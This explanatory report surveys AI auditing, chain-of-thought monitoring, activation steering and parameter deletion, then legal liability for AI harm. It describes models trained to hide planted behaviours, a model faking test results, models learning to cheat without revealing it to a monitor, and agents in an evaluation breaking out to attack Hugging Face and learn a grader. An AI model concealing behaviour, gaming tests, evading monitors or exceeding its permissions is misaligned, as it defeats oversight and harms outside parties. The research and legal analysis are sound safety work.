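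Four teams are too few to measure what each tool contributes, and people who already know the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made up to ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if one was right.

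| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many replies with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't use the model's internals. A second language model writes a wide range of prompts, and the agent reads the audited model's output. One audited model, for example, gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic. Its simulated user messages revealed this behaviour because it kept inventing users who worked there.

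The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by more than three percentage points on average. This is discouraging, because auditors would most want to look inside models that conceal their flaws well.

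The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from the tools. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty led them to confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

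A better auditor might therefore get more from the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between having good evidence and using it well to narrow as agents improve. Their results also come mainly from one base model with deliberately planted flaws, and flaws that arise by accident may leave different traces.

Auditors without internal tools also tend to do better when a model's replies reveal more about its behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted biases in clinical questions. The more often a model's bias was stated in its replies, the more often an auditor limited to prompts and replies discovered it (a correlation of 0.79).

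Developers now use internal signals when they assess new models. For example, the experiments in Anthropic's system cards, described earlier, changed whether a model treated a situation as a test. No simple alternative works well, since telling a model that a test situation is real may only make it more suspicious. The experiments can show that a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, but they can't show how often the model will misbehave once it is in use.

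### What the chain of thought leaves out

The chain of thought is the easiest part of a model's processing to inspect, because it is written in words. METR's investigators relied on it to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues found that some models trained to give bad advice referred in their reasoning to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT", something the original model hardly ever did.

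In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared two monitors for detecting cheating on programming tasks. The one that was also given the model's chain of thought caught considerably more cheating than the one that was given only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

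Models often leave out influences on their answers even without such training. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These models are old, and a longer task may force a model to write down more of its reasoning. Still, finding no suspicious remark in these models' reasoning was not enough to conclude that nothing improper had influenced the answer.

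OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way.

If the furniture company's agent writes "the sender is not the buyer, but I will include the address" in its chain of thought, monitoring software can stop the reply before it goes out, but the software can't detect the problem this way if the agent discloses the address without writing anything similar. The chain of thought is therefore worth monitoring, though an alarm is much more informative than the absence of one.

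### Steering a model by changing its activations

The vectors that researchers use to read a trait can also change it. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it writes:

h_new = h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In the two-activation example, an α of −0.5 changes activations of 3 and 1 to 2 and 1, halfway back to their values in an ordinary reply. Steering needs no further training, and an operator can adjust it or switch it off at any time.

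Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared it with the usual ways of changing a model's behaviour. They tried to make two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work each of 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

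score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. A fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores zero if the user asked for a cake recipe.

| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning (the best and worst of three kinds) | 0.74 and 0.62 |
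| ReFT-r1, a new steering method that Wu and colleagues devised | 0.54 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.24 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder's feature | 0.17 |

Simply asking the model worked best. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the request, so an operator can't keep increasing the steering strength, α, to make up for a weak effect.

The methods ranked differently when the task was to recognise whether a text contained a concept. The difference of averages reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for a language model that read the text and 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. Counting words scored 0.91, so much of this task was easy. The researchers note that the word count could exploit patterns in text that a language model had written.

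Bad labels may partly explain the sparse autoencoders' poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each. The features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, the weakest of the three kinds of fine-tuning in the table, but worse than an instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in a commercial product than in research.

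A user or an outsider can write text that competes with an instruction, which is an important weakness of prompting that this benchmark doesn't measure. They cannot directly change a model's activations, so steering might be a useful additional safeguard even where an instruction works better with cooperative users.

### Side effects on safety

Steering a model away from one unwanted trait can change its other traits. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that suppressing a trait after training makes a model less intelligent. Anthropic's researchers proposed *preventative steering* instead, which VentureBeat compares to a vaccination. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the parameters less towards that trait, and then removes the vector before the model is used.

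Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that preventative steering preserves general ability better, but that early checks did not cover refusals. They fine-tuned three open models on data that encourages hallucination or sycophancy, with different amounts of preventative steering, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

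| Model | Hallucination data: no steering → strongest | Sycophancy data: no steering → strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

Steering against hallucination made the models much safer on this benchmark, but they still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases on the study's measure. The steering therefore affected refusals more than hallucination. This is probably partly because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and the steering counteracted this damage.

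With the sycophancy data, the benchmarks gave conflicting results. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate of harmful answers on a second measure fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with a third set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both the improvements and the deterioration. Each result comes from a single run, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

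### Removing the ability to give harmful answers

Researchers can also delete parts of a model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, first collected harmful answers from models whose refusals they had disabled. For each parameter W, they calculated

importance = W × (change in the error per unit change in W)

averaged over the harmful answers. This estimates how much setting the parameter to zero would affect the model's ability to produce them. The team selected the parameters that contributed most, spared those that also mattered for ordinary tasks and set the rest to zero.

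Changing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) was enough to make harmful answers much rarer, even when the researchers used strong jailbreaks. Changing parameters they had identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer depend partly on the same parameters. Changing a random set of similar parameters did not have this effect.

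The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. They had lost much of their ability to write harmful answers but kept the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the lost ability, so anyone who can fine-tune such a model can undo most of the protection.

The deletion also made the models follow instructions less well and refuse harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about money. Orgad and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense".

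The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the team deleted a different small set of parameters before narrow harmful training, the models still learned the narrow behaviour but became less misaligned elsewhere. Deleting the parameters behind harmful answers did not have this effect, so a developer who has weakened one mechanism can't assume that the others are gone. Neither experiment tested a failure like the leaked address, where the model does something harmful during a harmless task.

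### How much to expect from interpretability

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set an ambitious goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan that could find a wide range of faults.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had become more doubtful. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues reported that simple linear probes recognised harmful intent in users' messages better than probes built on sparse autoencoders, especially on unfamiliar kinds of message. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, then described a broader shift from trying to understand whole models to working on specific safety problems where researchers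 can measure progress. It recommends trying simple methods first.

Wang and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson about sparse autoencoders, which helped them quickly identify features to investigate and make faster progress than they did with simpler methods. The two experiences are compatible because Google DeepMind's researchers knew what they were looking for and could train a probe to find it, whereas OpenAI's needed ideas about why a model had changed. However, sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit in AuditBench, where the agent also started without a specific target, so their value as a source of ideas remains uncertain.

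Nanda has also argued, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), that developers should treat interpretability as one layer of defence among several. This is the most reasonable position on the present evidence. An extra layer adds protection only if it catches failures that the other layers miss. Suppose tests miss 10% of a model's serious failures and an internal monitor misses half of them. If the two miss failures independently, 5% get past both, but if the monitor catches only failures that the tests also catch, 10% still get through.

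To show that interpretability predicts failures that tests miss, researchers would need to record their predictions in advance. They could train versions of a model on different data until 100 had passed the same thorough tests. One team would examine the versions' internals and predict which would fail, and on what kind of request. A second team, with the same time and money, would try to predict the same things by reading the training data and questioning the models. If 12 of the 20 versions the first team flagged later failed as predicted, compared with four of the other 80, that would be strong evidence, provided that the second team did clearly worse.

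Researchers have come close to this on a very small scale. Gao and colleagues used the circuit for closing brackets, described earlier, to predict that their model would fail on long lists, which their original examples did not include. To achieve the same for a commercial model, researchers would have to predict failures that nobody had planted. For people outside the company, the most useful prediction would be about harm to them, for instance that the furniture company's agent will disclose an address when a relative writes, even though it has passed every test with messages from strangers.

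## Who answers for harm that nobody predicted?

A developer could go on looking for failures for years, so at some point it has to decide that more testing isn't worth the money. Its decision depends partly on who will pay if the model harms someone. This remains uncertain, because courts have not yet fully tested how existing laws apply to AI, as McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*

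### Why a developer may skip worthwhile tests

Suppose a new model has a 3% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, and three more months of testing would cut that chance to 1% but cost the developer $10 million (invented figures). The tests would reduce the expected damage by 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million, so they are worth running for society as a whole. But if the developer expects to pay only a quarter of any damage, the tests save it $5 million, which is less than they cost. It would gain financially from testing only if it expected to pay more than half of any damage.

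A developer might expect to pay so little because some victims never learn that a model was involved, and others can't prove it. A company worth $250 million also can't pay much more than that, whatever a court orders. Kolt (2023) adds in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that AI developers don't bear the cost of harm spread thinly across society, so they have limited incentive to install safeguards against it. A developer may still test to protect its reputation or please its customers, but it will tend to give outsiders' losses too little weight.

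American judges sometimes compare the same quantities to decide whether someone was careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces a risk, P is the reduction in probability. In the example, B is $10 million and P × L is $20 million, so a developer that skipped the tests would be negligent. The Hand formula counts the whole loss, whereas the developer's own calculation includes only the part it expects to pay.

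Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. The table shows the developer's expected costs under each rule, assuming that a court would correctly find that a developer that ran the tests was careful.

| Rule and share of damage paid | Skips the tests | Runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all | $30 million | $20 million |
| Negligence, all | $30 million | $10 million |
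| Strict liability, a quarter | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Negligence, a quarter | $7.5 million | $10 million |

In this example, the share of the loss that the developer pays matters more than the liability rule. Under either rule, testing is cheaper for the developer than not testing if it pays the full loss, but not if it pays a quarter. Strict liability could still improve the incentive to test by raising that share, because victims could win without proving that the developer was careless.

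### Unpredictable output, foreseeable harm

In negligence law, people are responsible only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have expected, a requirement called *foreseeability*. Courts generally don't require the details of the harm to be foreseeable, so the unpredictability of an opaque model's outputs does not automatically excuse its developer. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), an eight-year-old boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended. The lamp exploded, which nobody could have expected, and burned him badly. Britain's highest court still allowed his claim, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them.

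Similarly, the furniture company could not have predicted that its agent would send this woman's address to this customer that day, but anyone who gives a language model access to thousands of addresses can foresee that it may disclose one.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how a court describes it. Harm described as "the model does something wrong" is always foreseeable, but a description as specific as "about 700 agents attack Hugging Face to learn how a grader works" never is. A fair description lies in between, at a level of detail where someone could have taken a precaution. For OpenAI, this might be "agents in a hacking test break out and enter other people's systems". That was foreseeable by July, since OpenAI already knew that agents in the same evaluation had taken over its package store.

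In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people can't foresee harmful AI behaviour, because models sound human but fail in ways that people don't. Developers could foresee more of it if they investigated, but they have little incentive to. Rane compares their position to cases in which courts make the better-informed side explain itself. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, for example, a court may infer that the owner was careless. That inference is weaker for AI, because barrels rarely fall when people take care, but a language model can produce harmful output even when its developer has taken every reasonable precaution.

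A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm on its own. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so courts must still decide who is liable for harm that nobody predicted.

### What a victim has to prove

Four kinds of law matter most in the American cases.

| Kind of law | What someone has to prove | Main difficulty with AI |
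|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness caused foreseeable harm | Few agreed standards of care |
| Product liability | A defect caused the harm | Whether a safer design was practical |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity's special danger caused the harm | Whether AI qualifies |
| Computer-crime laws | Someone knowingly or intentionally entered a system without permission | Perhaps no person meant to |

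Negligence law protects third parties as well as customers. According to Lawfare, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. But the general duty concerns injury and property damage, and duties about reputation and emotional harm are more limited. This matters because many of the harms described earlier were to reputations, privacy or business.

Victims also have to show that better care would have prevented their loss, usually on the balance of probabilities. In the example above, the tests would have prevented two out of three disasters, so a victim could probably show this. Suppose instead that cheaper tests cost $5 million and cut the risk from 3% to 2%. Skipping them would still be negligent, because they would reduce the expected harm by $10 million. But they would have prevented only one disaster in three, so each victim would probably lose in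 court. A developer could therefore skip many worthwhile precautions like these without having to pay damages.

Product liability is often less strict than it sounds. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that, since 1998, the leading American guidance for judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which resembles a negligence test. US law is also unsettled on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

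A jury can also divide the blame between a maker and a user. Naibel Benavides was standing beside a parked car in Florida when a Tesla on Autopilot hit and killed her. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver and one third to Tesla, although Rane writes that it was not convinced by Tesla's argument. Tesla's share, with punitive damages, came to about $243 million.

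Computer-crime laws have the opposite problem to negligence, because it is easy to prove the break-in but hard to prove the state of mind. The main federal statute applies to people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, notes that its drafters had humans in mind. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a work exercise, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had trained him. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so the rule that makes employers liable doesn't apply. Petrin (2026) also concludes that most corporate liability law can adapt to AI, but that rules requiring knowledge or intent are harder to apply.

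Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose that courts infer intent from an agent's conduct and attribute it to a person or company. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* lists their five factors, which include how far the agent departed from its instructions and whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles. OpenAI's agents would score highly on both. The proposal could work well for compensation, since courts already attribute employees' intentions to companies. It is harder to justify for criminal punishment, because the factors mostly describe the agent rather than what anyone at the company knew.

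### The case for strict liability

Weil argues that advanced AI development should be treated like blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, which remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. People who carry on these activities have to pay for harm that results from that danger. Under this rule, a victim of AI harm would not have to prove what careful training or containment looks like, in a field where even developers can't verify that a model is safe and where they hold most of the evidence.

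He would also require developers to carry insurance from the time they start using a model internally, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test and most AI rules apply only after release. For risks too large to insure, he suggests punitive damages after smaller accidents. If an accident that did $1 million of damage could just as easily have done $10 billion, paying only the $1 million would give the developer far too little reason to prevent the next one.

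Weil wrote within days of OpenAI's admission and judged that the company's precautions were not obviously careless. The reports published in August showed that OpenAI's staff had seen agents break out in May and June, so a negligence claim may be easier to win here than he expected. His argument is stronger for a developer that had no such warning.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, supports the same approach but identifies a serious legal obstacle. Courts have traditionally reserved this kind of strict liability for activities that threaten injury or property damage, whereas the July attack led to stolen data and a costly clean-up. The leading American formulation also excludes activities in common use and requires the danger itself to be foreseeable. Victims would therefore not have to prove carelessness, but they may still have to show that the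 danger was foreseeable. Running the furniture company's inbox would also be hard to describe as an abnormally dangerous activity, even if training the model behind it was one.

Developers can also object that they don't receive all the benefits of their models. If a model helps scientists find a medicine, most of the gain goes to patients. A developer that had to pay for all the harm might therefore do too little useful work. Scientific American's *Who Is Liable When AI Kills?* warns that uncertain rules and costly lawsuits could discourage investment in AI. These concerns are a better argument for limiting strict liability to the most dangerous work than for leaving victims to pay.

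According to Weil, bills in Rhode Island and New York take a narrower approach. They would make a developer liable, regardless of its precautions, if its AI system did something that would be unlawful for a person and no user or intermediary had intended it or been careless. The bills would cover the woman with the chair only if disclosing her address would have been unlawful for a human clerk.

### Owners and their animals

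Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their scheme, which sorts systems by risk and by whether anyone can answer for them.

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's information chatbot | Fox, such as a freely copied open model |
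| High risk | Pit bull, such as a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf, such as agents that earn money and create more agents |

Even a chatbot that seems harmless can hurt third parties. New York City's chatbot told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips. An employer who believed this might have taken money from workers who had never used the chatbot.

The comparison also shows that liability can depend on what the owner knew. Under the older common law, a dog's owner was strictly liable only if he knew the dog was dangerous, while a tiger's keeper was strictly liable whether or not he knew. If courts treated AI agents like dogs, OpenAI would be liable for the July attack because of what it had learned in May and June. Treating them like tigers would make OpenAI liable for the first break-in too.

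The scheme works least well for systems without owners. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, but anyone who wanted to avoid responsibility could leave them off. He also suggests holding untraceable agents liable as the law does corporations, with insurance pools or public funds to compensate victims. An agent with no money couldn't pay a judgment, so the money would have to come from those pools or funds. *Harvard Magazine* presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an owner, OpenAI, which failed to notice what they were doing.

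### Dividing responsibility among several companies

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, traces harm through five layers of human choice, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*. The layers might apply to the leaked address as follows.

| Layer | Choice |
|---|---|
| Objective | The developer rewards replies that customers like |
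| Training | The developer uses few examples of requests from strangers |
| Deployment | The furniture company lets the agent read every order |
| Use | A customer asks about a late delivery |
| Care after release | The company ignores an earlier complaint about a leak |

At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide the responsibility. The customer made a choice but did nothing wrong. The company could have prevented the leak by restricting access, so it probably bears more blame than the developer, who may not have known what data the agent would see.

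The framework is useful for organising evidence, and it does not require anyone to decide whether a machine can think. But it leaves the hardest decisions to the courts. Every layer depends on foreseeability, so the framework does not help victims of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Hilbert also concedes that the contributions of several companies are difficult to separate, and that victims may be unable to get the evidence. He proposes that, when foreseeable harm occurs, courts could presume that a company took too little care unless it shows otherwise.

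Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) go further in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*. They suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they prove they owed no duty of care. They would also allow partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem but not to fix it. For instance, the furniture company can't retrain the model, but it could tell the developer about the leak.

How a court divides liability can affect how much the victim recovers. Suppose the woman loses $100,000, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the furniture company, which has gone bankrupt, and 40% to the developer. If each pays only its own share, she receives $40,000. Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the full amount from the developer, which then bears the risk that the furniture company can't repay its part. Hilbert cites American hazardous waste law, under which one polluter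 may have to pay for an entire clean-up when the harm can't be divided among the polluters.

A compensation fund could help victims who can't prove that anyone was at fault. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* notes that such a fund can make compensation easier to obtain but may not deter carelessness enough without strong regulation. In the opening example, a developer that paid the same contribution whatever it did would save nothing by running the tests.

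### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, and LASST is seeking a court order against further break-ins rather than damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

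LASST relies on California's computer-crime law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. To address intent, it alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It cites, among other things, OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and give agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. The published reports more clearly support the claim that OpenAI ignored warnings than the claim that anyone there knew about the attack as it happened.

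LASST must also show that it has a right to sue. It says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but LASST will have to show that it spent those resources on something other than preparing its lawsuit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems. It also alleges a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a community. The state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social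 value.

The state says OpenAI told it that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. Lotz mentions tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic agent behaviour, so the number depends on what one counts.

Bonta wants court orders, repayment of money and any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, though the state could argue that misleading statements to many users count as many more violations. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to outsiders than the penalties.

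Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, whereas OpenAI has called it a rare and unexpected combination of events. Both can be right, because a kind of harm can be predictable even when the particular sequence of events that causes it is not. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The second claim may hurt OpenAI's case as well as help it. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly argue that it was unforeseeable, though it can still argue that it took as much care as anyone else.

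The nuisance claim is uncertain because courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends. A California appeal court applied it to lead paint makers in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to an opioid maker in 2021. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either of California's claims against OpenAI.

Other official actions concern wider complaints. Florida accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On 28 September the state asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to children and dangerous advice when California filed its case (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes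 After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, though an investigation is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A person who suffers harm must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

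That could still be very hard to prove for an opaque model, so the directive makes proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes the defect or link, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

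But the directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The table shows how it would apply to cases like those described earlier if they had happened in the EU and the claimant could show a defect.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after a false sentence in medical notes | Yes |
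| A stranger's disclosed address | Only resulting harm of a covered kind, such as an injury |
| A solar company's cancelled contracts | No |
| An AI company's cost of rebuilding its servers | No |
| A job applicant's loss through discrimination | No |

The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The test is what could have been discovered, not what the company knew, so a developer can't use the defence merely because it didn't look. But a court will have to decide whether the defect is one surprising output, which nobody could have found, or a general tendency to disclose private data, which ordinary tests might have revealed.

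The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the remaining losses by making negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over discrimination, reputation or business losses therefore depend mostly on national law, which can still be effective, as the Munich publishers' case against Google suggests.

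### What insurers cover

Insurance can make liability more effective by ensuring there is money to pay victims, and it could also reward testing. In the opening example, an insurer covering the full $1 billion could cut the developer's premium by about $20 million if it knew the tests had reduced the risk from 3% to 1%. If the policy paid at most $250 million, the reduction would be only $5 million, and the developer would again skip the tests. An insurer with no record of claims for similar models would also struggle to tell a 3% risk from a 1% risk.

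Some insurers have been trying to avoid these risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An ordinary business policy may therefore cover or exclude a leak by the furniture company's agent, depending on the wording.

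Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Munich Re has sold performance guarantees for AI since 2018. Such insurers can examine a system before they agree to cover it, which gives a company a reason to test its system.

The correlated failures described earlier are also a problem for insurers, because one faulty update to a shared model could bring claims from thousands of companies at once. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would therefore probably need limits on cover, with public money or some other arrangement to pay for the largest disasters.

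### Whether liability discourages testing

Companies are generally liable if they knew or should have known about a danger, according to DT Next's *Product liability*. A developer that tests its model may discover a danger and then have to explain in court why it released the model anyway, so it might prefer not to find out about dangers.

The lawsuits against OpenAI give some support to this worry. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and LASST's complaint quotes the company's own account of the attack. Other developers may decide to write less down. But there is no good evidence so far that the lawsuits have led them to test or disclose less.

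Suppose a victim of an untested model has a 25% chance of winning full compensation, but test reports would raise that chance to 75% by showing that the developer knew of a danger. Testing would cost the developer $10 million and reduce expected damage from $30 million to $10 million, but the developer's expected payments to victims would stay at $7.5 million. If courts instead counted the absence of tests against a developer, the chances might be reversed, to 75% without tests and 25% with them.

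| Effect of tests in court | Cost without tests | Cost with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Help the victim | $7.5 million | $17.5 million |
| Help the developer | $22.5 million | $12.5 million |

Existing law already discourages deliberate ignorance to some extent. The "should have known" standard applies to a developer that failed to run tests a reasonable competitor would have run, and LASST's allegation of wilful blindness shows how ignorance can become part of a case. Petrin adds that harm to third parties can lead to claims against a company's directors, which gives them a personal reason to ask what the company's tests have found. Under strict liability, whether a developer has to compensate victims would not depend on what it knew, although its knowledge could still affect punitive damages.

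Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable and that companies should not use AI where it could seriously hurt people. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed results, letting independent testers try the system on a representative range of real uses, and letting others check the data. In some cases Rane would offer a *safe harbour*, or protection from liability, to developers that disclose dangers voluntarily. Rane understates current disclosure by claiming that the main developers publish no such analyses. Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, but they choose what to include, so the case for outside testers remains.

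American courts already use a limited version of this idea. If a shop repairs a broken step after someone falls, the victim usually can't use the repair as evidence that the shop had been careless, because allowing that would discourage repairs. Legislators could similarly restrict the use of a developer's test results in court when the developer acted on them promptly and reported them to a regulator. Protecting every test would go too far, since a developer could find a serious danger, release the model unchanged and keep the evidence from the people the model hurt.

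A safe harbour could also reward the wrong tests, such as customer satisfaction surveys, which can produce excellent scores even while an agent leaks strangers' addresses. To protect third parties, the required tests would have to measure harm to people outside the conversation, and the safe harbour would have to end when new complaints showed that the tests had missed something.
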